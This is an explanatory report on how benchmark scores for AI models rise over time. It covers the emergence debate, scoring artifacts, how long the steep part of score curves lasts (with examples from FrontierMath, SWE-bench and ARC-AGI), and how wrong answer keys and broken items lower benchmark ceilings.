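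### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

The best-known debate about hidden progress began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In eight examples from five families of models, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above chance.

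On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. The rise took the most compute on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on it when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a Google model of broadly similar design, later beat chance with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so the earlier models had failed because they were too small.

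Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring method partly explained the sudden jumps. They noted that when a long answer must match exactly, steady improvement can go undetected until the score rises abruptly. On six tasks, they also measured the models' loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. Loss fell even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They considered the scoring method at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

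Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability come mainly from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. The table shows how this affects the score as p rises steadily.

| Chance of getting each token right | 5-token answer entirely right | 20-token answer entirely right | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
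| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

They then supposed that the loss per token falls as a power of model size N. With a constant c and a positive exponent a, the chance of a perfect answer becomes

accuracy = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

This curve is a lopsided S when plotted against the logarithm of N. With an exponent of 0.5, if one model has 50% accuracy, a model 100 times larger would reach 93%, but one 100 times smaller would score only 0.1%. Accuracy approaches zero much faster as N shrinks than it approaches 100% as N grows, which is why the start of the rise looks so sudden.

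A longer answer moves this curve to the right without changing its shape. For the same accuracy, an answer k times as long requires a model k^(1/a) times as large. If the exponent a is 0.5, an answer 10 times as long requires a model 100 times as large. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor for the more general case of answers with many fields that must all be correct.

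Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two tasks: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they re-scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, so its earlier score of zero was partly due to too few questions.

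"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score replaced multiple-choice accuracy.

The arithmetic experiment is the strongest evidence for this argument, because only the scoring changed. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics overall. The jump in accuracy is still real for some users. Someone who needs a whole sum to be right gains little from a model that gets most of the digits, so the improvement they see does arrive late and quickly.

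### Evidence that scoring explains only part of the flat start

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 30 models of different sizes, all trained on the same mix of text, by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The climb began at the same loss for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

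Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they switched to continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the right answer did not start to rise until the loss fell below 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they caution that this need not mean better performance on the task. A model that is still guessing can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident. This weakens the LaMDA result, since its smoother Brier curve could partly reflect better-calibrated guesses.

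Du and colleagues suggest that the two groups of tests differ in difficulty. RACE, a reading test, has nearly the same format as MMLU, but its answers are in a passage that the model can read, and scores on it improved from the start. This fits the item-difficulty account of the S-curve, in which a score stays flat while nearly all the items are too hard for the model. Changing the metric would not reveal much progress on a test that hard.

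Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the way multiple-choice tests are scored weakens the correlation between a model's results and its training compute. They calculated this correlation for each question in twelve benchmarks, using five model families and a series of measures that ran from the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer to ordinary accuracy. With the log probability, about 90% of the questions on ARC Challenge had a correlation above 0.75. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, and fell further when they used accuracy.

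Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because probability also moves among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets the remaining 0.6, it answers wrongly. Probabilities on wrong options also tended to rise with compute, and they could vary by many orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right answer. These shifts do not cancel out over many questions, because whether an answer is right depends on which option has the highest probability. The Brier score is continuous but had the same weakness, so a continuous metric is not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. This may help explain why Epoch AI's 2023 forecasts had some of their largest errors on multiple-choice tasks.

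Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports a middle position. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance relates to pretraining loss. After a suitable change of scale, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not remove it.

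*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides more direct evidence against a purely metric-based explanation. It compares models trained from different random starting points, only some of which learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on. To check whether exact-match scoring had created this split, the researchers used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the token it handled worst, and the results still fell into separate clusters. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a small model's output also changed abruptly at the same point in training.

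These experiments show that abrupt learning happens, but they involve small models, and a frontier curve combines results from many developers' models on benchmarks with hundreds of items. Sudden gains on individual skills could easily average out into a smooth rise. Exact-match scoring probably accounts for much of the flat start on tests with long answers. On difficult exams such as MMLU, the lack of items that weaker models can solve seems to matter more. A long flat start, like the one on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, does not by itself show which of these explanations applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether an apparent jump persists when the metric, the selection of items or the prompt changes, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

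### Scores below chance

A score can also fall below chance. On a test of 198 four-option questions, a score of 15% is more than three standard errors below chance, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it. The correction for guessing gives −13%, which makes no sense as a share of known answers.

A model can improve and still score no better than chance when the wrong options attract models with partial knowledge. TruthfulQA, for example, includes questions that its designers chose because GPT-3 models tended to get them wrong, and Wei and colleagues report that even the largest of those models did not beat chance. A somewhat better model may do worse on such questions because it has learned a common misconception but not its correction.

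*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six datasets by difficulty and found different trends as models grew. Results on the hardest questions got worse before they improved. Results on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then rose steadily. These trends can offset each other, so a flat average may hide progress on the easy questions. Plotting the groups separately requires no further testing if the results for each question are available.

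### Formatting and refusals

A capable model can also score at or below chance because the marking program cannot read its answers. Suppose a model would get 70% of the questions on a four-option test right, but writes only 30% of its answers in the required format. If the program marks the rest as wrong, the score is 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Fixing the instructions or the marking program could raise the same model's score to 70%, which would look like a sudden gain in ability on a frontier curve.

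The prompt can matter as much as the format. According to Du and colleagues, researchers thought pretrained language models could not solve mathematical word problems like those in GSM8K until they began prompting the models to write out intermediate steps. But Wei and colleagues found that this method beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 operations, so tests on small models alone would have made it look useless.

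Refusals have become a more serious problem as developers add safety filters. In 2026, filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screened each prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and either blocked a flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two GPQA Diamond scores from the testing company Vals AI. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, second on the company's list, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but 55.56%, in 94th place, when every refusal counted as a failure. The filters must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions.

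Neither number measures Fable 5's capability alone, since the first includes another model's answers and the second includes questions that Fable 5 never received. Vals AI met refusals nearly 100% of the time on a test made up entirely of biology questions. Counting those refusals as failures would have produced a score close to zero, far below chance. A low score cannot lower a frontier curve, but blocked prompts can keep the curve flat while models improve. The filters diverted Fable 5 on every ProgramBench task that evaluators tried, so they could not tell from those runs whether the model would have raised the benchmark's score above the floor.

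## How long the steep part of the curve lasts

The rise time is the time the frontier curve takes to go from 20% to 80% of the distance between floor and ceiling. It equals the capability that models must gain to cross that stretch divided by the capability they gain each year.

### From slope to months

The logit of 20% is −1.39 and the logit of 80% is +1.39. On a benchmark that follows score = σ(α(C − D)), the logit of the score is α(C − D), so crossing the steep part takes a capability gain of

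width = 2 ln 4 / α ≈ 2.77/α

If the best model's capability grows by g a year, then

rise time ≈ 2.77/(αg) years

The length of the rise does not depend on the difficulty D, so a harder benchmark with the same slope starts rising later but takes just as long. The choice of 20% and 80% is a convention, but it matters when comparing figures, because going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/α, nearly 60% longer than going from 20% to 80%.

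Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the slopes of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point. WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

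Converting those widths into months requires a rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that a line with one bend fitted the frontier's capability, which grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. Two models that appear on both scales allow their units to be converted to ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 in their units and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150. One unit therefore equals about 24 ECI points, so the two rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year.

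This conversion mixes two versions of the index. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs by least squares in 2025, while the published slopes come from the Bayesian model that *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced. Fixing the scale at two models does not guarantee that the versions agree elsewhere on it. However, a separate Epoch AI estimate made directly in ECI points gave similar results, with 8.3 points a year before April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 after (13 to 18).

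The most recent full estimate, based on data from September 2026, is slightly lower. Epoch AI fitted a line through the scores of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that they rose by 14 points a year. Scores for record-setting non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

| Pace of the frontier | Rise time on ARC-AGI | Rise time on WeirdML |
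| --- | --- | --- |
| About 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 19 months | 50 months |
| About 16 points a year (after April 2024) | 10 months | 25 months |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models, to June 2026) | 11 months | 30 months |

Because the pace is uncertain, the length of the steep part is too. At 13 to 18 points a year, it lasts 9 to 12 months on ARC-AGI and 23 to 32 months on WeirdML.

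Progress at the frontier may also have sped up since then. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Extending the line for reasoning models gives a frontier score of about 168 for that month, with a 90% prediction interval that reaches 174. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier gained 24 points in 15 months, or 19 a year. At that rate, the two rises would shorten to about 8 and 22 months. But one model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence for a new trend.

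### Steps instead of a smooth line

The frontier advances in steps, when developers release better models. The 13 reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026 came out about 53 days apart on average. Most raised the record by one to three points, but o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a 6-point gain is enough to raise the score from 35% to 65% in one release.

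One can allow for this by looking up which models crossed the two levels. On ARC-AGI, the fitted curve reaches 20% at an ECI of 138.8 and 80% at 152.0. By Epoch AI's estimates, o1 was the first model to pass the lower level, in December 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass the upper one, 11 months later in November 2025. On WeirdML, the levels are 128.1 and 162.7. GPT-4o passed the lower one in May 2024. Claude Fable 5 just missed the upper one in June 2026, with an ECI of 162.5, and GPT-6 Astra had passed it by September, about 28 months after GPT-4o passed the lower one.

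Both results are close to the figures in the table, but they check only the assumption of steady growth, because the scores still come from fitted curves. A proper test needs models' actual scores.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 had one of the fastest recorded rises. It consists of 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take experts weeks to solve, and Epoch AI scores models on 48 of them. The best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, which solved one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, up from the previous record of 19%.

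Epoch AI later issued a revised version of FrontierMath with faulty problems corrected. Scores on that version were about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It also solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

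| Model | Release | ECI | Score | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best at launch | July 2025 | | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150 | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 | about 75% | revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 88% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 98% | revised |

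GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model above 20% and Fable 5 the first in this table above 80%, so the rise from 20% to 80% took about six months. These dates are approximate. The earlier record of 19% was nine problems out of 48, and one more would have put it above 20%. The estimate is eight months if counted from GPT-5 Pro, which was clearly below 20%, to Fable 5, and a little over four if counted from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5, which was still below 80%.

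The change of version is a bigger problem, because correcting faulty problems can raise the score of a model that has not improved. The effect of the revision can be roughly estimated by comparing the scores with each model's ECI. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, both scored on the original version, the logit rose by 0.24 per ECI point. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5, which was scored on the revised version, it rose by 0.38. If the first slope had held throughout, the full rise would have taken 11 or 12 ECI points, or about ten months at 14 points a year. But that slope is based on only two scores from a 48-problem test, each with a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points, so it is too uncertain to show how much the revision contributed. Even ten months would be slightly faster than the figure for ARC-AGI.

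### Recorded rise times

The table below compares this history with six others. All the 20% and 80% marks assume a ceiling of 100%. MMLU and GPQA Diamond have a floor of 25%, so their marks fall at scores of 40% and 85%. The other tests have a floor at or near zero. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields.

| Benchmark | First score past the 20% mark | First score past the 80% mark | Months |
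| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, September 2020, at launch) | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 30 |
| MATH | 50% (Minerva, June 2022) | 84% (GPT-4 with a code interpreter, August 2023) | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024, at launch) | 81% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | at least 15 |
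| METR's task suite | 36% (GPT-4, March 2023) | not by November 2025 (75%, Claude Opus 4.5) | more than 32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27% (OpenAI's deep research agent, February 2025) | not by April 2026 (about 50%) | more than 14 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 6 |

The first recorded scores on MMLU and SWE-bench Verified were already above 20%, so the early part of each curve is missing from the record.

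On MATH, a set of competition problems, the start of the steep part is missing for another reason. Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on scientific and mathematical text, raised the record from 7% to 50% in one step, so no published score shows when a gradually improving model would have crossed 20%.

The end of a rise can be equally hard to date. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 with a score of 88% on GPQA Diamond, but the version it released in April 2025 scored 83%, just under the mark. Counting only released models would therefore make the rise longer than nine months. The curve has since flattened. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, about five points above the o3 preview's score a year earlier.

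Lowering the assumed ceiling to the 94% that Krakauer fitted to MMLU reduces the upper mark from 85% to 80%, but GPT-4 is still the first model past it.

The seven rise times range from six months to more than 32, with a median of a little over 14 months. The steep part of a prominent benchmark's curve therefore seems to have usually lasted between half a year and two and a half years, with recent benchmarks towards the short end. This generalisation is weak because only three of the seven histories have scores both below and above each mark, and one of those three benchmarks changed version midway.

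The selection is also biased, because people mostly remember and tabulate the benchmarks that models went on to solve. A test like ProgramBench, where the best models score barely above the floor, has no rise time yet. If its rise is slow, it will join the list years after the fast ones. Rise times therefore appear to shorten over time partly because, among benchmarks launched in 2025, only those with a short rise have had time to finish.

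### Why rise times differ

The general pace of AI progress explains some of the variation. MMLU scores rose almost entirely before progress sped up in 2024, while FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose entirely afterward. At the earlier pace of 8 ECI points a year, MMLU's 30-month rise corresponds to about 20 points. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the same gain would take 17 months.

How much the pace changed is uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of 2. Epoch AI later estimated, in ECI points, that the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3.1 times and that the change happened between March 2023 and August 2024.

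Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of trend to the early part of each measure's history and comparing how well they predicted the later part. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best for the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. This makes the acceleration hard to doubt, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the current pace is still uncertain.

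The length of the steep part also differs between benchmarks whose scores rose over overlapping periods, and a shared pace of AI progress cannot explain that difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 33% with GPT-4o (ECI about 129) to 81% with Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI about 150). Those two points imply a slope of 0.10 and a width of 27 ECI points. The same calculation for FrontierMath Tier 4, from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5, gives a width of 7 ECI points.

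The obvious explanation is the spread of difficulty. SWE-bench Verified mixes repairs that take an engineer a few minutes with others that take hours, whereas Tier 4 contains only problems meant to be at research level.

METR's task suite has an even wider spread, with tasks that take from seconds to many hours. Each doubling of the time horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the overall score, so the climb from 20% to 80% needs about ten doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that one doubling corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points. Ten doublings would then correspond to about 50 ECI points, or three and a half years at 14 points a year. The recorded scores fit this estimate, since the best score took 32 months to gain another 39 percentage points after GPT-4 scored 36% in March 2023.

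#### Pace in the tested skill

Benchmark scores rise with progress in the skill being tested, which can differ from progress in general. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. At 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between the two skills equals about five months of progress. The gap at the frontier is only 3 points, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering.

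A constant lead in one skill would make scores on that skill's benchmarks rise earlier but not faster. A lead changes the rise time only if it grows or shrinks while the score is climbing, which may have happened with FrontierMath. Tier 4's six-month rise implies that the slope multiplied by the yearly growth in capability was about 5.5. If Tier 4 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, mathematical capability must have grown by 26 points a year, nearly twice the general rate. If it grew at the general rate, the slope must have been 0.4. The Tier 4 scores alone cannot distinguish the effect of a narrow test from that of fast progress in mathematics, and both probably contributed.

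#### Training aimed at the task

Skills improve at different rates largely because developers choose which ones to train for. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that clearly accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

The exception was an index built from the second version of WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too few to detect a real acceleration. If progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, the 25 to 30 months calculated above are too short, because they assume that its scores benefited from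 the faster general pace.

Training on the benchmark's own problems would be a more troubling way to shorten a rise. Tier 4 allows a check for this because OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, one would expect a higher success rate on those, so the jump to 31% does not look like memorisation. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the check covers only this one run.

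#### Thinking time and tools

A new way of using models can also raise the whole frontier at once. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's line for them was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at about 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. The jump would have shortened the rise of a benchmark that was halfway up its curve by about that much, while a benchmark still on the floor would have started its rise earlier. GPQA Diamond was halfway up its curve, and the nine months between Claude 3 Opus and o3 include the jump.

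Tools and repeated attempts can also raise a model's score. GPT-4 passed 80% on MATH only with a code interpreter and a procedure for checking and voting on its answers. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 80% in May 2025 when Anthropic let it make several attempts in parallel and select the best. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80% without parallel attempts that November. Counting scores from parallel attempts therefore puts the upper end of the rise six months earlier and reduces the shortest possible rise time from 15 months to nine.

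The largest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC-AGI series. The foundation that runs it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. According to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. The benchmark is still in the middle of its steep part by the first score but finished by the second. Rise times are comparable between benchmarks only if the rules on tools, attempts and thinking time stayed roughly the same throughout each rise, and in most of the histories above they did not.

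## Ceilings set by wrong answers and broken questions

On many benchmarks, a perfect model would score below 100% because the answer key contains errors and some questions have no correct answer as written. These faults lower the plateau of the S-curve, and can make a benchmark look half solved when models have already solved nearly every solvable question. The recorded rise times do not account for this lower ceiling.

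### How faults change the score

Suppose that a share e of the items are faulty. A model solves a share p of the sound items, and on the faulty ones its answer matches the key with probability q. Its measured score is

s = (1 − e)p + eq

If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 97% of the sound items and never matches a wrong key scores 0.94 × 0.97, or about 91%. A faultless model has p = 1, so the ceiling is

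L = 1 − e(1 − q)

The value of q depends on the type of fault. If the key marks the wrong option, a model that answers correctly will never match it, so q is 0 and the ceiling is 1 − e. If two options are equally defensible, the model has an even chance of picking the one in the key, so q is 0.5. If 10% of a test's questions have this second fault, the ceiling is 95%.

When q is 0, dividing the measured score by the ceiling gives the share of sound items solved. A score of 90% under a ceiling of 92% means the model has solved about 98% of them and can gain only 2 more points.

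In the table below, 8% of the items are faulty, q is 0, and the logit of the share of sound items solved rises by 1 each year. The last two columns show what an analyst would calculate from the measured score if they assumed a ceiling of 100%.

| Year | Sound items solved | Measured score | Logit of measured score | Apparent progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 46% | −0.16 | |
| 1 | 73% | 67% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
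| 2 | 88% | 81% | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 1.96 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 2.24 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 2.36 | 0.13 |

Wrong answer keys and broken questions shrink each yearly gain in percentage points by only 8%. But when scores are converted into capability, these faults make progress appear to have slowed to about an eighth of its true pace by year 5.

Epoch AI avoids this by rescaling scores before it calculates the ECI. The rescaling corrects for guessing and, where the error rate is known, sets the highest possible score to 1. Near the top, the corrected score is sensitive to the ceiling used. A measured 90% means the model solved 99% of the sound items if the ceiling is 91%, but 95% if the ceiling is 95%. At the pace shown in the table, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

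### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a **wrong answer in the key**. Auditors look for questions where several strong models give the same answer but the key has a different one, then ask an expert to solve them from scratch.

**Ambiguous questions** have more than one defensible answer. Auditors can find them by having several experts answer independently without seeing the answer key. If the experts disagree, the question is probably ambiguous.

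Missing information is common in software tasks. One SWE-bench Verified task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. Auditors find such cases by comparing the task description with the tests. They also need access to the surrounding code, because a competent programmer could fill some gaps by reading it.

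**Tests that reject correct solutions** are harder to spot because the original programmer's solution passes them. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that is not named in the task. A programmer who gives the function another name fails even if the repair is correct. Auditors find these faults by reading failed attempts alongside the tests.

Running the reference solution through the tests will not reveal this last fault. In METR (2026), the human-written reference solutions for SWE-bench passed 100% of the automated tests, but project maintainers accepted only 68% of the same solutions. METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI solutions by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. The 68% directly measures the ceiling under human review, but the 100% does not measure the ceiling on the automated tests for someone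 who has never seen the reference solution.

### What audits have found

| Benchmark | Items that auditors checked | Share found faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (labelled photographs) | Labels flagged by an algorithm | At least 6% of all labels |
| MMLU | 100 questions from each of 57 subjects | 6.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | 29%, or about 18% in a later review |
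| SWE-bench Verified (2025 audit) | 40 of 85 tasks that five leading systems all failed | 5–10% of all tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (2026 audit) | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59% of those, or 16% of all tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter | About 30% of all tasks |
| FrontierMath | Problems in all four tiers, with AI assistance | 42% of all problems |

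The ImageNet figure comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed about half of the flags, which put the average error rate at no less than 3.3%.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, a set known as MMLU-Redux. Errors were concentrated in certain subjects and affected 57% of the virology questions they examined. The overall error rate implies a ceiling of about 94% for MMLU, the same as in Krakauer's fitted curve.

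Faulty questions do not explain every remaining mistake. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 older benchmarks by inspecting questions that leading models got wrong. On the resulting "platinum benchmarks", the best models still failed some elementary mathematics problems.

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam vary with the auditor's standard. The research organisation FutureHouse used an AI agent to search the scientific literature and had human experts check the agent's findings. It concluded in 2025 that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's organisers later estimated the error rate for those subjects at about 18%.

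On GPQA Diamond, the scores limit how many answers in the key can be wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2%, so its answers differed from the key on only about 13 of the 198 questions. Any other faulty questions must be ones where the model happened to match the key.

#### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gave the first estimate of the remaining errors. Of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, Brand and Denain examined 40 and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate applied to all 85, 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. Because the sample was so small, the 6% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 8%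 through chance alone.

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced unstated details of the solution, and in another 18.8% they checked for functions that the description left out. If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%.

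Both audits covered tasks that models often fail. Checking these tasks is an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions, but it misses tests that accept bad ones, since models tend to pass those.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27% of the public set) as broken. Five human engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 249 (34%) as broken. OpenAI's estimate is 30%, between the two results.

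### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath had the largest revision. In early second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, leaving 338.

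The final error rate is about eight times the early estimate. The problems are so hard that having people check every one thoroughly is very expensive. OpenAI likewise found that more capable models make faults in benchmarks easier to detect. A low error rate from an old audit may therefore reflect the limits of the audit more than the quality of the benchmark.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the correction raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar. The known 40% error rate on the original Tier 4 implies a ceiling of 60%, if no model matched a faulty answer key. The table shows the original scores divided by that ceiling. The score for GPT-5.4 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

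| Model, in order of release | Version | Published score | Estimated share of sound problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | revised | about 75% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | revised | 88% | 88% |

The record nearly doubles between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the published scores, but rises by 12 points once the scores are rescaled. Rescaling also makes the record rise more steadily with general capability. Its logit rises by a little under 0.3 per ECI point both from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro and from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5, so most of the speed-up in the published scores probably came from the change of benchmark version.

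GPT-5 Pro is now just above the 20% mark, which moves the start of the steep part from December to October 2025 and lengthens the rise time from six months to eight. These are still rough estimates, partly because the repaired problems may be harder or easier than the rest.

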